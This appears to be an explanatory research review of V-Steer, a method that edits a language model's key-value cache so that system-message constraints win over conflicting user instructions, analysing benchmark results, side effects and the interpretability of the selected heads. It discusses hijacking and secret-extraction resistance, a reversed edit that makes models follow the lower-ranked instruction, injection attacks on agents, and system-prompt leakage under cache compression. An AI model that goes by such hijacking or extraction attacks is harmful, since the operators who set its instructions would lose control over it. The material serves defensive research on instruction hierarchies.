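V-Steer with the prompt slightly beat another training method, HieraCRO, on three of four models when averaged over the whole benchmark, by 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-32B, 1.7 on Qwen2.5-14B and 1.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. V-Steer alone beat it only on Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison leaves out the reasoning-based training in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, which gained about 20 points in conflicts.

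With V-Steer, the model scored only 4 and 0 on the two tool tasks, but these scores are not evidence about priority, because the model evidently can't handle the tool format at all. Without steering, it scored 8 and 0 even when the tool output didn't conflict with anything, compared with 85 and 91 when the same material came in a single message.

### Who marks the spans

The researchers knew where the conflicting text was in both benchmarks. For *Control Illusion*, a program searched for the exact words of each constraint. For *IHEval*, the benchmark's annotations identified the lower-ranked instruction. In the formatting category, V-Steer weakened the user's conflicting sentence and strengthened the rest of the user's message. In the task category, it strengthened the user's entire message, including the conflicting request, and weakened only earlier turns of the conversation, so it weakened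 nothing in tasks without earlier turns. The rise from 9.8 to 40.3 on tasks therefore can't be attributed to suppressing the lower-ranked instruction.

This exception exists because the user's message also contains the data the model has to work on. The coarse version, which weakens the whole message, scored 10.0 on tasks without the prompt, about the same as no steering.

Real applications have no such annotations, but another language model can find the constraints. With one example in its instructions, it did nearly as well as the exact search. Using whole messages also worked for most *Control Illusion* prompts, though obedience on Llama-3.1-8B dropped to 49% on one set of longer prompts.

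The researchers also tried using the model's own attention to locate the conflict. They sorted the heads of one layer into two groups by what they attended to, and took the stretch of text that each group attended to most. This version, V-Auto, reached only 34% on the prompts where using whole messages reached 83%, and it still relied on the message roles to decide which stretch to strengthen. At least in that layer, the heads don't divide neatly into those that attend to the system message and those that attend to the user's.

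Other cache edits also require deciding what to suppress. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) edits the cache to teach models which text not to follow.

### Side effects

On Llama-3.1-8B, editing every head instead of only the selected ones raised obedience by 0.4 to 1.4 points. It also raised the share of replies that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. The check counts a reply as collapsed only if it repeats a five-token sequence more than twice, so it would miss a fluent answer that ignores the question.

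For general ability, the researchers could test only the coarse version, because ordinary exam questions contain no conflicting constraints to mark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. The losses on a reasoning test and on IFEval were about 2 points each. Most of the MMLU loss comes from weakening the user's message:

| Multiplier on the user's message | MMLU | Obedience in conflicts |
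|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.1% | 6.8% |
| 1 (system message strengthened only) | 64.2% | 42.5% |
| 0.75 | 64.2% | 60.6% |
| 0.25 (default) | 57.6% | 82.9% |

A mild reduction is thus free on this test, while the default setting buys another 22 points of obedience for 6.6 points of knowledge.

V-Steer should also have no effect when the user's request agrees with the system's. On the *IHEval* tasks with aligned instructions, the average fell by only 2 points, but resistance to hijacking fell from 66.2 to 57.6 and resistance to extraction of secrets fell from 64.1 to 56.6. The method doesn't check for a conflict. It selects heads by comparing contributions, and in any prompt with two marked spans, some heads will draw more on the lower-ranked one.

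Safety scores can also mislead in the other direction. Raising the multiplier on the higher-ranked text from 2.5 to 5 and removing the lower-ranked text's values entirely increased resistance to hijacking from 30% to 90%, but reduced accuracy on a classification task from 95% to 27%. The attacks failed because the model no longer wrote coherent text. These figures come from 30 examples per task, but some of the gain in hijacking resistance at the default strength, from 19 to 59, may have the same cause.

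### Reversing the edit

The researchers also turned V-Steer round on the socially framed prompts from *Control Illusion*, which put both constraints in one user message. There it weakened the chief executive's constraint, for instance, and strengthened the intern's. On Llama-3.1-8B, obedience to the chief executive fell from 42% to 15%. Obedience to a majority of experts fell from 44% to 13%, and the other two models showed drops of similar size. (Some of the drop could be replies that satisfied neither constraint.)

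The reversal is evidence that the edit works inside a single message, without a role boundary between the instructions. It also shows that the ranking comes from outside the model, as it does with attention steering. A test of whether the model compares its sources' ranks in the heads V-Steer selects should change only the rank and check whether the model's choice changes. V-Steer doesn't test that, because it changes the strength of the text itself.

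### What the selected heads reveal

The appendices contain three checks on the choice of heads, all on Llama-3.1-8B. Ranges cover four types of prompt.

| Heads edited | Obedience to the system | Replies that collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by attribution | 79–86% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradients | 79–86% | 0.02% |
| All | 81–86% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 59–69% | 0.35% |
| Only those not selected | 5–16% | 0.38% |

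Editing the unselected heads had almost no effect on obedience, which stood at 7 to 11% without steering. At first sight, this means that V-Steer has found the heads responsible for the conflict. But the arithmetic of the method makes the result likely in advance. The edit changes a head's direct contribution to "Je" by

2.5 × (system's contribution) − 0.75 × (user's contribution).

In an unselected head, the system's text contributes to "Je" about as much as the user's text does, or more. When the system's contribution is clearly positive, strengthening its text *raises* the score of "Je". The control confirms that the sign of a contribution matters, but its result would be much the same if the heads had nothing to do with rank.

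Editing a random half of the heads recovered most of the gain, so the effect doesn't depend on a small, special set of heads. However, the comparison isn't matched for size, because the random control always edits half the heads, regardless of how many the attribution selects.

Attribution can also misjudge a head because it counts only what the head adds directly to the final score and leaves out what later layers do with it. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head in a four-layer model whose output later heads mostly erased. Attribution scored the head as favouring "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard, even when the researchers fed the head unrelated text. They recommend checking attribution by changing a component's input and watching the result. The gradient version of V-Steer, which performed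 equally well, partly addresses this problem because gradients include effects through later layers.

Another weakness is that V-Steer scores one word in isolation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a variant of this scoring that uses the difference between two candidate words. In the example, the user's instruction adds 0.6 to "Je" through one head. If it also added 0.8 to "The", its net effect through that head would be to make an English reply more likely, but V-Steer would still select the head and weaken the user's text there.

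There is some evidence that the selection of heads is stable, since it hardly changed when the system message included a statement that the model must always follow the message's constraint. This may explain why such statements have so little effect. But V-Steer selects heads anew for each prompt, and the researchers leave open whether these heads form "stable and causally meaningful role-priority circuits".

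Work on the residual stream gives reasons for doubt. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model treats a command as an instruction to carry out or as data to process. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could tell the two apart even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer (AUC 0.92). The researchers then copied only the component along this "role" direction from one run into another. Up to layer 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% when they copied everything except that component.

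The direction must carry information about which tool the user wants as well as about role. Both runs contained genuine user requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, so they didn't differ in role, even though the result looks like a role signal controlling behaviour.

In attacks on agents, Yu and colleagues found that edits at a single position had less effect in later layers during longer tasks, but edits across the whole injected text or at repeated steps still made the attacks less successful. V-Steer's edit also covers a whole instruction and remains in the cache for every later token, which may be one reason for its large effects. Directions estimated on one source of text, such as tool outputs, worked poorly on others, such as stored memories. If all sources shared a single priority signal, the directions should have transferred better.

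### The untested order

V-Steer's definitions allow the higher-ranked instruction to come before or after the other, but in every system–user test on *Control Illusion*, the system message came first. The socially framed constraints appear in both orders, though the researchers report only the average.

Reversing the messages could change what the edit does, because a system message that comes last can absorb some of the user's request into its stored values, which it can't do when it comes first. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), for example, the position of the word "upon" adds 10 to the score of the next word, but only half of that comes from "upon" itself. Multiplying the values of a late system message by 3.5 would also multiply whatever they had absorbed from "Answer in French".

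Research on compressing the cache to save memory gives another reason to run this test. According to *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2026), compression can make a model ignore some instructions completely, and instruction order is one factor in how readily the model leaks its system prompt.
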